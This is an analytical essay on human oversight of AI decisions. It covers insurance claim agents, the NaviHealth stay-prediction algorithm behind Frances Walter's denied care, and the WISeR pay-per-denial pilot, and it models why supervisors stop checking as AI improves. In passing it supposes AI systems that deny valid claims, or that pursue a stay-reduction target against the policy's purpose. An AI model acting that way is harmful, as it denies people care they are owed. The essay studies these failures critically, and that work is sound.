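# Human accountability for supervised AI decisions, and why oversight duties fail under economic pressure

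## What supervising an AI decision involves

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the job of checking an AI system's decisions and correcting or stopping the system when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, many US health plans must have a medical professional review every denial, and companies promise it in their own policies. They usually also promise that, because a person checks the decisions, a person is accountable for the results. Both promises are hard to keep because careful checking takes time, most of what the checker sees turns out to be fine, and firms buy AI systems largely to save time.

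In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia, Project Nemo, to process claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes a hypothetical customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. Seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one step of a task on their own) then work on it. One plans the work and another handles data security. Others check that her policy covers spoilage, that bad weather hit her area and that nothing suggests fraud, and one calculates the payment. The last agent writes a summary of the others' decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after Laura files it. An Allianz executive says "ultimate responsibility" always rests with the claims professional.

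That claims professional is the supervisor, whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop the system's decisions. Allianz is the deployer because it uses the system and employs the supervisor. The developer is whoever builds the system. Allianz's own teams designed and launched Nemo, so Allianz is also the developer here, but an insurer that bought such a tool from a software firm would have a separate developer. Laura is the affected person, who sees the result but very little of the process behind it. An override occurs when the supervisor rejects or changes what the agents proposed. An oversight duty is any obligation to supervise, whether it comes from law, contract or a professional rule.

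Health insurers already commonly use AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large US health insurers in 16 states, which found that 84% used AI for some operational purpose and 37% used it for prior authorization, where a doctor must ask the insurer's permission before treating a patient.

### Three arrangements

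Laura's reviewer approves each decision before it takes effect, which practitioners call having a human in the loop. Each case adds to the work. Suppose a storm brings in 1,000 claims in a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or ten people working a full day, while one person can do it at thirty seconds each. The reviewer needs the claim's file and the authority to refuse or change that decision, and usually has little say over anything wider.

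A supervisor may instead watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong (a human on the loop), as someone overseeing self-driving vehicles does. The supervisor must stay attentive the whole time the system runs, including long stretches when nothing happens. Warning signs have to arrive early enough to act on, and the supervisor must be able to stop the system without asking anyone, because an accident could happen before they get an answer.

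People can also set limits in advance and audit the results afterwards. Allianz comes close to this in its German pet insurance, where fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The system sends a case to a human expert when it is uncertain, so nobody reviews a claim beforehand if the system is confident but wrong. Only a later comparison of decisions with outcomes would reveal the error. Auditing takes time in proportion to the sample size, so it handles large volumes far better than case-by-case approval does. Auditors need records of what the system decided and what turned out to be true, and the authority to tighten the limits, send the system back for retraining or switch it off. Audits can also expose faults that don't show in any single case, such as worse treatment of one group of customers. However,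 by the time an audit finds a wrong decision, the people affected have already lived with it.

These arrangements can be combined. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs several layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who study the system's behaviour over weeks and redesign it, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer looks for a pattern across many reports, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the conditions it handles badly. Allianz also layers its supervision in Australia. It sends potential rejections of food claims to experienced handlers and gives managers dashboards that compare the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

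The label "human in the loop" is a poor guide to how a firm supervises its AI. Allianz uses it for its approach in Australia, where a person makes every payout decision. It also uses the label for a general principle that designated people monitor a system and can intervene, and it applies that principle to a business where half of German pet claims are processed without a human decision.

### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

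When a supervised decision does harm, "who is responsible?" can mean at least four things: who or what caused the harm, or who, if anyone, is morally responsible (deserves blame), accountable (must explain the decision to a person or body that can impose consequences), or liable (owes compensation or a penalty under the law).

Moral responsibility is the hardest of these to define. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets out two conditions for it, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adopted from earlier work on free will. The way the person decides to act must respond to reasons for and against, and it must be the person's own. A reviewer who would sign whatever appeared on the screen fails the first condition at the moment of signing, because even an excellent reason to refuse would not have stopped them. One might still blame the reviewer for falling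 into the habit, or the employer for arranging the work so that it could not be finished any other way.

The four can fall to different parties, as they did in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case in a 2023 investigation for the health news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A company called NaviHealth managed nursing-home care for her insurer, Security Health Plan, and used an algorithm to estimate how long patients would need to stay. It estimated 16.6 days for Walter. A NaviHealth medical director cited that number in asserting that she no longer met the coverage criteria, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress herself or get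 to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars. NaviHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage determinations.

On this account, the estimate was one cause of the denial, but it makes no sense to blame software. The medical director is the obvious candidate for moral responsibility, though how much blame is fair depends on what the director had read and how free they were to disagree, which the published records don't show. Liability fell on Security Health Plan, which had contracted the work out.

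The insurer had to be able to defend its decision before a judge. By 2023, managers inside NaviHealth were also questioning the case managers, who assembled patients' records and recommended for or against more care. The case managers did not make the final decision and owed the patients no money, but they had to explain why a patient had stayed longer than the algorithm predicted. This is a real form of accountability, but it discourages staff from checking the algorithm's predictions.

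### What a supervisor needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, meaning harms that become rarer or less severe. The ambition can vary. A supervisor may only have to take over when the system breaks down, or may have to catch its errors, or (hardest) may have to intervene so selectively that person and system together do better than either alone. Laura's reviewer has to catch errors, and for that he or she needs:

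- time to examine the case, and more of it for difficult cases;
- knowledge of the subject, and of the ways this particular system tends to fail;
- information that has not passed through the system under review;
- the power to override, with the override actually taking effect;
- no penalty for using that power.

None of these makes up for the lack of another. A reviewer with an hour for each file but no independent information can spend the hour rereading the system's summary. In health insurance, Mello and colleagues point out, AI tools that gather and summarise the evidence may give medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. The reviewer of Laura's claim could be misled in the same way. If the weather agent matched her outage to the wrong storm, the summary would report a confirmed storm, and the reviewer would find the mistake only by opening the weather record. Mello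 and colleagues want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary and recommendation of denial, and they accept that this saves less time.

A supervisor's power to override an AI decision depends partly on the software. In Liu and Xu's example, a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change the result in the system, and the changed result must be the one that takes effect. A form that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval subtly penalizes disagreement by making it more work, even if no manager ever discourages it.

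The framework from Gaube and colleagues divides the same needs into more specific conditions. To monitor, a supervisor must have the relevant signs available, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the supervisor must have authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible given its effort and cost. The framework came out of a seminar of specialists from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, who tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring showed that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other. Such findings are useful for design, but they do not show how much harm an organisation prevents by meeting the conditions.

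Supervisors who have all five can still check badly, in fairly predictable ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads supervisors to act on wrong advice and to miss problems because the system raised no alarm. A reviewer may discount a contradicting document even when it is open on the screen.

Vigilance loss is a decline in attention during long monitoring for something that rarely happens. People are poor at this kind of monitoring, whatever their motives, and supervising a system that seldom errs requires it.

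Skill loss is slower. A claims handler who once investigated claims from scratch and now approves finished proposals gets less practice, and a newcomer may never get any. Supervising thus gradually erodes the expertise that made the person a suitable supervisor. The system may also get worse. Mello and colleagues warn that some tools learn from which outputs their users accept, so an error that a reviewer wrongly approves can make later errors more likely.

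### Economic pressure

Economic pressure on supervision is anything in pay, staffing or the market that leaves the supervisor or the deployer worse off for checking a decision than for skipping the check. It can exist without anyone being told to skip checks.

Output targets are the most direct form of economic pressure. According to the internal documents described in the STAT articles on the Pulitzer Prizes page, NaviHealth wanted case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to the total for all of a case manager's patients. Under the 1% target, ten patients allotted a total of 100 days could stay 101, so an extra week for one patient required shorter stays for others. One case manager said that a list of 27 patients had grown to 40 in a recent week, and that handling them all properly was impossible.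 Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal. UnitedHealth, which owns NaviHealth, denies that it gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care, and a NaviHealth spokesperson called the target one of several measures of performance. The documents show that the target existed, but how strictly managers enforced it is disputed, and the accounts of strict enforcement come from three former employees.

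The effects of staffing cuts are less visible. Allianz reports that Nemo cut the processing time for small food claims from around seven days to less than one, and says the time saved is for complex claims. Another deployer could instead use the saving to employ fewer people. It would then have only enough reviewers for a quick look at each file, and nobody to spare when a storm brings in thousands of claims at once.

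Pay by volume rewards making more decisions, or more decisions of one kind. One example is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies, which may use AI, review the requests. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays the companies for each refusal that meets its conditions, with the amount tied to the procedure's average cost, and pays nothing for approvals. The American Hospital Association put the companies' share at 10% to 20% of the savings, in a letter quoted by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff. For a $5,000 procedure, that would be $500 to $1,000 per refusal before adjustments.

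CMS built in several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, CMS audits the companies and cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions, doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and a company forfeits its payment if the patient's side wins on appeal. The last safeguard works only when somebody appeals, and in US health insurance generally, only a small fraction of denials are appealed. The clinician also works for a company that earns more when he or she agrees with a proposed refusal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS confronted four of the six companies within weeks of the launch over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, in letters that became public in October 2026. The letters are evidence that CMS was monitoring the companies, but they do not establish that the payment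 formula caused the denials.

Competition between firms sustains the other pressures. An insurer that gives its reviewers five minutes per claim pays ten times as much for review as a rival that gives them thirty seconds, and it settles claims later. Customers can compare premiums and payout times, but not how carefully reviewers read their files.

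## Deciding which decisions need a human who answers for them

People who want a human in charge of an AI system's decisions often say that somebody has to be responsible. That claim draws on at least four arguments. Someone should take the blame for harm and make up for it. People are more careful when they expect to answer for their mistakes. People affected by a decision deserve reasons and a chance to object. Somebody must be able to stop a system that is failing.

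It helps to separate paying compensation from stopping a faulty system, because they often call for different people. Compensation takes money, which an insurer has and a claims reviewer usually doesn't. Stopping a faulty system takes authority over the whole system, which reviewers also rarely have.

### Four arguments for human accountability

The argument from blame starts with a rule for ordinary machines, which Matthias (2004) sets out in *The responsibility gap*. The operator answers for the harm if the machine worked as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it didn't. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule seems fair because it holds the party in control responsible, and we hold people responsible when they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.

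Matthias argued that machines that learn break this rule. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift has no defect, since it learns by trial and error and some errors are unavoidable. Its manufacturer couldn't have predicted this one, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person meets the conditions for blame. Unlike the lift, many current AI systems don't learn while in use, but another of his points applies to them. A neural network doesn't store what it has learned as a list of rules, so its developer has to infer from tests how it will treat a new case.

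Matthias considered asking a human expert to verify each decision and take responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. This argument overlooks insurance firms, which have experts and use AI to get more decisions out of each of them. Still, every minute of checking reduces the saving the firm wanted, and Matthias listed cost among the factors that can make supervision impossible.

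Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may not be to blame, since they may have warned the army about its limits and cannot control what it has learned since. The officer who launched it would be responsible if the weapon were just inaccurate, like a long-range shell, but less clearly so if it really chose its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

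This conclusion is about killing by weapons far more independent than those of 2007, so it doesn't apply to a refused claim for AUD 250 of spoiled food. Sparrow also observed that human approval only partly solves the problem when the human relies on information that a machine has already interpreted. His example is a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is hard to say how far the pilot is to blame for firing. An insurance reviewer who reads only the system's summary of a claim is in much the same position.

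Deterrence is a more practical argument. Sparrow warned that if nobody could identify who was responsible for war crimes, prosecutions would be pointless and armies would fight worse wars. *Find the Gap*, an article on responsibility and AI, describes a gentler version from the philosopher Manuel Vargas, in which holding people responsible gradually makes them more trustworthy. *Find the Gap* adds that they must have some ability to improve.

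That condition matters a great deal for supervisors, because a reviewer who has thirty seconds for each file can't get more time by being more afraid of mistakes. The reviewer can only choose what is safest for themselves, which may be to agree with the system, since an approval that turns out badly is easier to defend than an override that does. NaviHealth's case managers were under that kind of pressure. To deter careless decisions, it is usually better to hold accountable the people who set targets and staffing levels than the person who signs.

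One argument for having a human answer for a decision is that the people it affects need reasons they can contest. Sparrow held that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why that person acted as they did. People who suffer lesser harms seem entitled to something similar. An algorithm's estimate of how long Frances Walter would stay would have given her nothing to dispute except the algorithm, but if she had been told that she could now dress herself, she could have pointed to her medical notes, which contradicted that.

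People contesting a decision also need someone with the power to change it, preferably not the person who made it. So this argument mainly supports having a human decide appeals. It supports involving a human before the decision only where people rarely appeal or where the appeal comes too late, as Walter's did.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop a failing system, whether or not that person deserves blame for anything. A careless employee mishandles only their own cases, but a software fault recurs in every similar case until somebody intervenes. A supervisor who sees one file at a time may never notice the repetition. For most systems, this is a reason to have a person who watches many cases and can switch the system off. It supports human approval of each decision only if a single mistake would be irreversible.

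### What meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, and it was popular partly because nobody had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or might be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that does the harm. They took the two conditions for personal responsibility from earlier work on free will (acting in a way that responds to reasons, through a process that is one's own) and applied them to the whole arrangement of people, software and screens.

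A system meets the condition they call tracking if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very accurately, but it did this by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A long record of right answers is therefore weak evidence of tracking if the cases were all alike. They don't require perfect tracking, and accept that people must set a threshold of reliability for each use.

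A system can respond correctly to the immediate reasons for each action and still miss the larger purpose those actions should serve. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) borrow the example of a self-driving car that responds to every reason to brake or merge but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an insurer's system might read every medical document correctly but work toward a target for shorter stays, even though the policy promised necessary care.

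Tracing requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have the required understanding, but the condition is not met because no single person has all of it.

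Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving well at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, they argue, a pilot should check before the flight whether the cockpit's automation will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible. By this standard, a reviewer who accepts a job that plainly can't be done properly bears some responsibility for what follows. How much depends on whether the reviewer could have known this and could have refused.

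Suppose an insurer copies Allianz's process for spoiled food claims but drops the experienced handlers and lets any reviewer sign refusals based on the summary. Its weather agent tends to miss small local storms. After one such storm, a customer files a claim and attaches a notice from the electricity company confirming the outage. The agents find no storm on record and propose a refusal, and the reviewer reads the summary and signs.

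Tracking fails because the insurer would have refused the claim with or without the notice. Tracing also fails, because the reviewer doesn't know that the weather agent misses small storms. The engineers do know, but they assume that reviewers open the weather record. The signature may have made things worse by giving the engineers a reason not to fix the fault.

A signature isn't necessary either. If the agents gave the notice its proper weight, and a head of claims knew the system's usual errors and accepted having to answer for them, the arrangement would meet both conditions without a reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, as they think a person can control an outcome from a distance and well in advance. Others in the weapons debate, such as Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision shortly before each attack.

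The account doesn't specify whose reasons count, and in health insurance the insurer, the regulator and the patient may have different ones. Meeting its two conditions makes it clear whom to blame, but doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and so would an insurer whose software reliably refused valid claims because its managers wanted that.

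Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control still has no generally accepted definition, which makes it hard to write into law. The idea has had some practical use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Suryana and colleagues, who applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The method showed where drivers' expectations differed from what the car did, and where drivers did not consistently follow the rules for using it. It did not produce a score that a regulator could use to pass or fail a system.

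### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, think the responsibility gap is a confusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't the kind of thing one can blame, then there was never a proper target for blame and nothing is missing, just as when lightning causes harm.

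A post on an Oxford ethics blog, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), attacks Sparrow in a similar way. It argues that a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't, and that if it isn't, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain. Sparrow had already described a case that doesn't fit this choice. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't fully control, but are too young to answer for them. He thought advanced weapons might end up in the same position.

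It is hard to say whether any AI system is in that position now, but supervision doesn't depend much on the answer. Danaher takes five separate gaps from a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles: there may be nobody to explain the harm in public, nobody to blame, nobody to pay for it, nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody willing to take responsibility. Tigard's dilemma is about blame. If he is right, a patient whose insurer wrongly stopped her care might have no one to resent, but she would still need her money back, and somebody would still have to correct the system.

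One can also deny the gap by pointing to a kind of control that Matthias and Sparrow undervalue. The officer doesn't choose the weapon's targets, but could have kept it on the ground, so whether it endangers anyone depends on the officer's order. Danaher reports a related argument by Sven Nyholm, that we already hold people responsible for subordinates they supervise and direct, and can treat machines in the same way. I find this persuasive

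 as far as it goes. What it establishes, though, is the responsibility of whoever decided to use the system, which in an insurance company means a manager and not the reviewer.

Sparrow worried that this is unfair to the officer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Consent removes some of the unfairness but gives the person no more control over the machine. A firm could pay someone to accept the blame and change nothing else. That person would be close to what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

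Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that we should welcome some of them. He bases this on tragic choices, where every option leaves a serious obligation unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, will wrong one of them whatever she does, and may suffer for it for years. Letting a machine choose could spare her that burden, but only if we don't then look for a person to blame. He applies this argument only to some choices and some machines.

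Few insurance decisions are tragic in this sense. Whether Walter could get to the bathroom without help was a question of fact, and an insurer that got it wrong did not face two conflicting duties. Even in the ventilator case, somebody chose the rule that the machine applies. The families can reasonably ask that person to defend it, whether or not anyone blames the doctor.

### Organisations, and machines that do better alone

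If blaming a reviewer is unfair, one might hold the organisation answerable instead. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for autonomous weapons. A company also has a hierarchy, and can pay compensation, change the software and hire more reviewers.

Baum and colleagues argue that this can be fair even when nobody was careless, because whoever sets an AI agent to work had an earlier chance to take precautions and so owes an explanation to the people the agent harms. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would use up the time she wanted to save, and occasionally checking overall patterns could miss a breach of confidence. She should instead write rules in advance, say when the agent must hand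 a message back to her, and inspect what it did. If something goes wrong, the rules may have been bad, the system may have misread or broken them, or nobody may have inspected the results properly, and the explanation would differ in each case.

Holding an organisation answerable may not change how anyone inside it behaves. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* argues that when responsibility for robots in caregiving is spread over designers, clinicians and institutions, it becomes nobody's particular concern. An organisation can also treat compensation as a running cost. It therefore needs good records and a named person on the inside with the authority to change the system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the records must show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence they had and when they could have intervened.

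A more radical objection is that human checks can make decisions worse. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that the more a medical AI system outperforms people, the stronger the moral case for deferring to it. For example, a system might get 20 decisions in 1,000 wrong. If an insurer pays a supervisor who catches half of these mistakes but also overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 20, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 30.

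This is a good argument against useless checks, and anyone who requires a human check should have to show that it improves the results. It is a weaker argument against accountability. A system that is better on average may still be worse for patients with a rare condition, or may deteriorate when circumstances change, and someone has to monitor it to find out. Accuracy also doesn't compensate a patient who is one of the 20.

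### A test for each decision

The four arguments give different answers about when someone should approve each case:

| Argument | Favours approval of each case when | Needs only an accountable organisation when |
|---|---|---|
| Blame and redress | money cannot repair the harm | the organisation can put things right and pay for the loss |
| Deterrence | the supervisor has the time and power to prevent the mistake | mistakes come mainly from design, staffing or targets |
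| Reasons and contest | people seldom appeal, or an appeal comes too late | people get real reasons and a quick human review |
| Control | one mistake is irreversible and a human has time to catch it | mistakes are reversible, and someone can stop the system |

Before using the table, the deployer should ask whether a supervisor would improve the decision with the time and information they will actually have. If not, requiring approval for each case will produce little more than signatures. The deployer should then give the supervisor more time or better information, or limit the system to decisions that don't need approval.

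Under all four arguments, Laura's claim can be paid without individual approval. A mistaken payment costs the insurer a little money, and an audit can find it. Refusing her is slightly different. Many people won't bother to appeal over AUD 250, so a human check on refusals is reasonable, though a quick and easy appeal might work as well. Ending Walter's nursing care should clearly need prior approval from someone who has read her notes and can say no. She needed the care at once, and a payment a year later could not give her those weeks back.

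Liu and Xu offer a simpler rule based on risk, under which AI may decide low-risk matters alone, humans supervise moderate-risk decisions, and a human makes the final decision when the risk is high. The rule is easy to apply and gives sensible answers in most cases, but risk isn't the only thing that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that modern aircraft carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and that pilots defer to these systems by default in a split-second emergency. The risk is high, but waiting for a human's approval could kill everyone on board. Accountability there has to rest with the people who design, test and maintain the system, and with the pilot for checking it beforehand.

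The arguments conflict most sharply when a decision is grave, there is time for a human to review it, and the AI system makes fewer mistakes alone. Concern for accuracy then favours leaving the human out, while the argument from reasons and contest favours keeping one, at least for people who will never appeal. One compromise is to let the system decide, give every refused person an automatic and prompt human review, and make a named manager answer for the overall error rate. Some people would still have to wait for a correction, so this is acceptable only if their care or income continues in the meantime. If it can't, the deployer has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in order to have a human look at each case before the harm is done, and none of the four arguments settles that.

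## Working out whether a supervisor has reason to check

Human review of each case helps only if the supervisor actually checks. Managers rarely see the effort that checking takes, and a supervisor who skips it usually gets away with it because the AI was probably right. We can work out with simple algebra how much a supervisor must have at stake for checking to be worth the effort, and that amount rises as the AI gets better.

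### The condition for checking

Take a supervisor who cares only about their own interests and has one AI decision to approve. Approving it unread costs nothing, while checking it costs *c* in time and effort. The check makes a difference only if the AI got the case wrong, which has probability *p*, and the supervisor then finds the mistake, which has probability *q*. Let *S* be the supervisor's personal stake, meaning what they gain by catching an error or lose by missing it. On average a check is worth *p* × *q* × *S* to them, so they will make it only if

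*p · q · S ≥ c*

Suppose a check takes six minutes, the supervisor's time is worth $60 an hour, and a proper check finds 80% of the AI's errors. Then *c* is $6 and *q* is 0.8. If the AI errs once in 100 cases, *S* must be at least 6 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $750. The minimum rises to $7,500 at one error in 1,000 and to $75,000 at one in 10,000, which is about seven months' pay at that hourly rate.

These figures are averages over all missed errors, including those that nobody notices. If only one missed error in ten is traced to the supervisor, a stake of $7,500 requires a penalty of $75,000 for each one traced.

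Suppose each missed error does $100,000 of harm to somebody. A check then prevents an average of $800 of harm when the error rate is 1 in 100, $80 when it is 1 in 1,000 and $8 when it is 1 in 10,000. All three amounts exceed the $6 cost of a check, so checking is worthwhile for society at all three error rates, even though the supervisor has less reason to do it as errors become rarer.

This assumes that supervisors stay equally good at finding errors as errors become rarer, which is doubtful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are costly, points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If the detection rate fell to 40% when one case in 10,000 contained an error, the supervisor would need a stake of $150,000 to have reason to check. Each check would prevent only $4 of harm on average, so checking every case would cost more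 overall than it saved.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a fuller version of this trade-off in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to the AI, or hand it to the AI and check the result with varying effort. Their "verification surplus" has the same form as the condition above. It is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times a stake, minus the cost of checking. But their stake is smaller than *S*, because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. If redoing a case takes an hour, each error our supervisor catches costs another $60.

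In this model, a better AI can make the final work worse. People who do a task well by hand but are poor at spotting errors may hand it over once the AI is good enough to make that easier, then check too little. Overestimating the AI's accuracy makes this more likely, and supervisors can easily overestimate it because errors are rare. Someone who reviews 80 files a day will see an AI error about once every 12 working days if the error rate is one in 1,000, and once every 125 if it is one in 10,000.

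Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's output, while spending about a third less time. The AI alone succeeded in 14. From this they infer that the clinician caught roughly 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and a difference of two cases prove very little. Still, the AI was wrong more often than right by this strict standard, so the example is a reason not to attribute every missed error to the rarity of AI errors.

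There is better evidence that effort responds to the quantities in the condition. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which to a supervisor roughly means a low *p*. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgment, so they did not calculate as accurately as the model assumes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort (a lower *c*) or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable (a higher *S*).

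### The deployer's calculation

The deployer pays for the supervisor's time, so it compares the cost of a check with the part of the prevented harm that it would otherwise have borne through refunds, damages, fines or lost customers. At one error in 1,000, a check prevents $80 of harm, so the deployer gains by funding it only if it expects to bear at least $6 of that $80, or 7.5%. At one error in 10,000, the threshold rises to 75%.

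| AI error rate | Stake the supervisor needs | Harm one check prevents, on average | Share of harm the deployer must bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $750 | $800 | 0.75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $7,500 | $80 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $75,000 | $8 | 75% |

The deployer's share of the loss depends heavily on the kind of error. An insurer that pays an invalid claim loses the whole amount. If it refuses a valid one, it keeps the money unless the customer appeals and wins, so it profits from wrongful refusals unless appeals, fines and lost customers cost it more than the refusals save. A purely self-interested insurer would therefore check payments and leave refusals unchecked, even though customers most need a human to check refusals. Allianz does the opposite in Australia by sending possible rejections to experienced handlers, so either it expects wrongful refusals to cost it a lot or it isn't purely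 self-interested.

Checks also cost more when they require an expert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "verification cost disease", in which rising wages for experts make audits more expensive and tempt companies to run high-stakes tasks with no human oversight. If six minutes of a specialist's time cost $30, and the AI made one error in 1,000 decisions, the deployer would have to bear at least 37.5% of the harm for the check to be worthwhile. At one error in 10,000, the check would cost more than the $8 of harm it prevents on average.

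All this assumes that checking works. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, ran simulations in which a human and a machine together could do worse than either alone, because the human added cost without improving the result enough. The firms were simulated, but the logic is sound. A deployer that doubts its supervisors catch many errors has little reason to pay for more of their time, and without that time they will catch few.

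### The contracting paradox

Suppose the deployer bears enough of the harm to want its supervisors to check. It can't easily see how carefully they read, so it might offer a bonus for every file that turns out to be right.

At one error in 1,000, checking raises the chance that a file is right by 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08 of a percentage point. The bonus has to be $7,500 to make that worth $6 of effort. But the supervisor collects the bonus on nearly every file, whether or not they check it, because the AI is right 999 times in 1,000. The deployer would therefore pay about $7,500 a file for a $6 check that prevents $80 of harm.

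In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, described the "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a better AI makes it more expensive to keep a human attentive. If the human is paid for accuracy, that cost grows in inverse proportion to the error rate. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager may respond by limiting or delaying the use of AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Managers may do this even when a human and an AI working together would give the best results.

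The paradox arises only if the deployer uses rewards. If the deployer could fine the supervisor $7,500 for each missed error, the incentive would be just as strong, and a diligent supervisor would pay only $1.50 a file on average. Few employees could pay such fines, though, let alone compensate a victim for $100,000 of harm.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that a firm might prefer a worse AI. In their model, an employee and an AI both look for the best project, and the employee works less hard when the AI is likely to find it anyway. In one simple version, the employee wants exactly what the firm wants and always finds the best project when working alone. If the firm adds an AI that finds it half the time, the employee's own chance of finding it also drops to a half. Together they find it only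 75% of the time, so the firm would have been better off without the AI.

That result holds only if employees' effort falls steeply as the AI improves. If it falls less steeply, a better AI always helps the firm. The model is about searching rather than checking, but the temptation is the same, and Athey and colleagues call it falling "asleep at the wheel".

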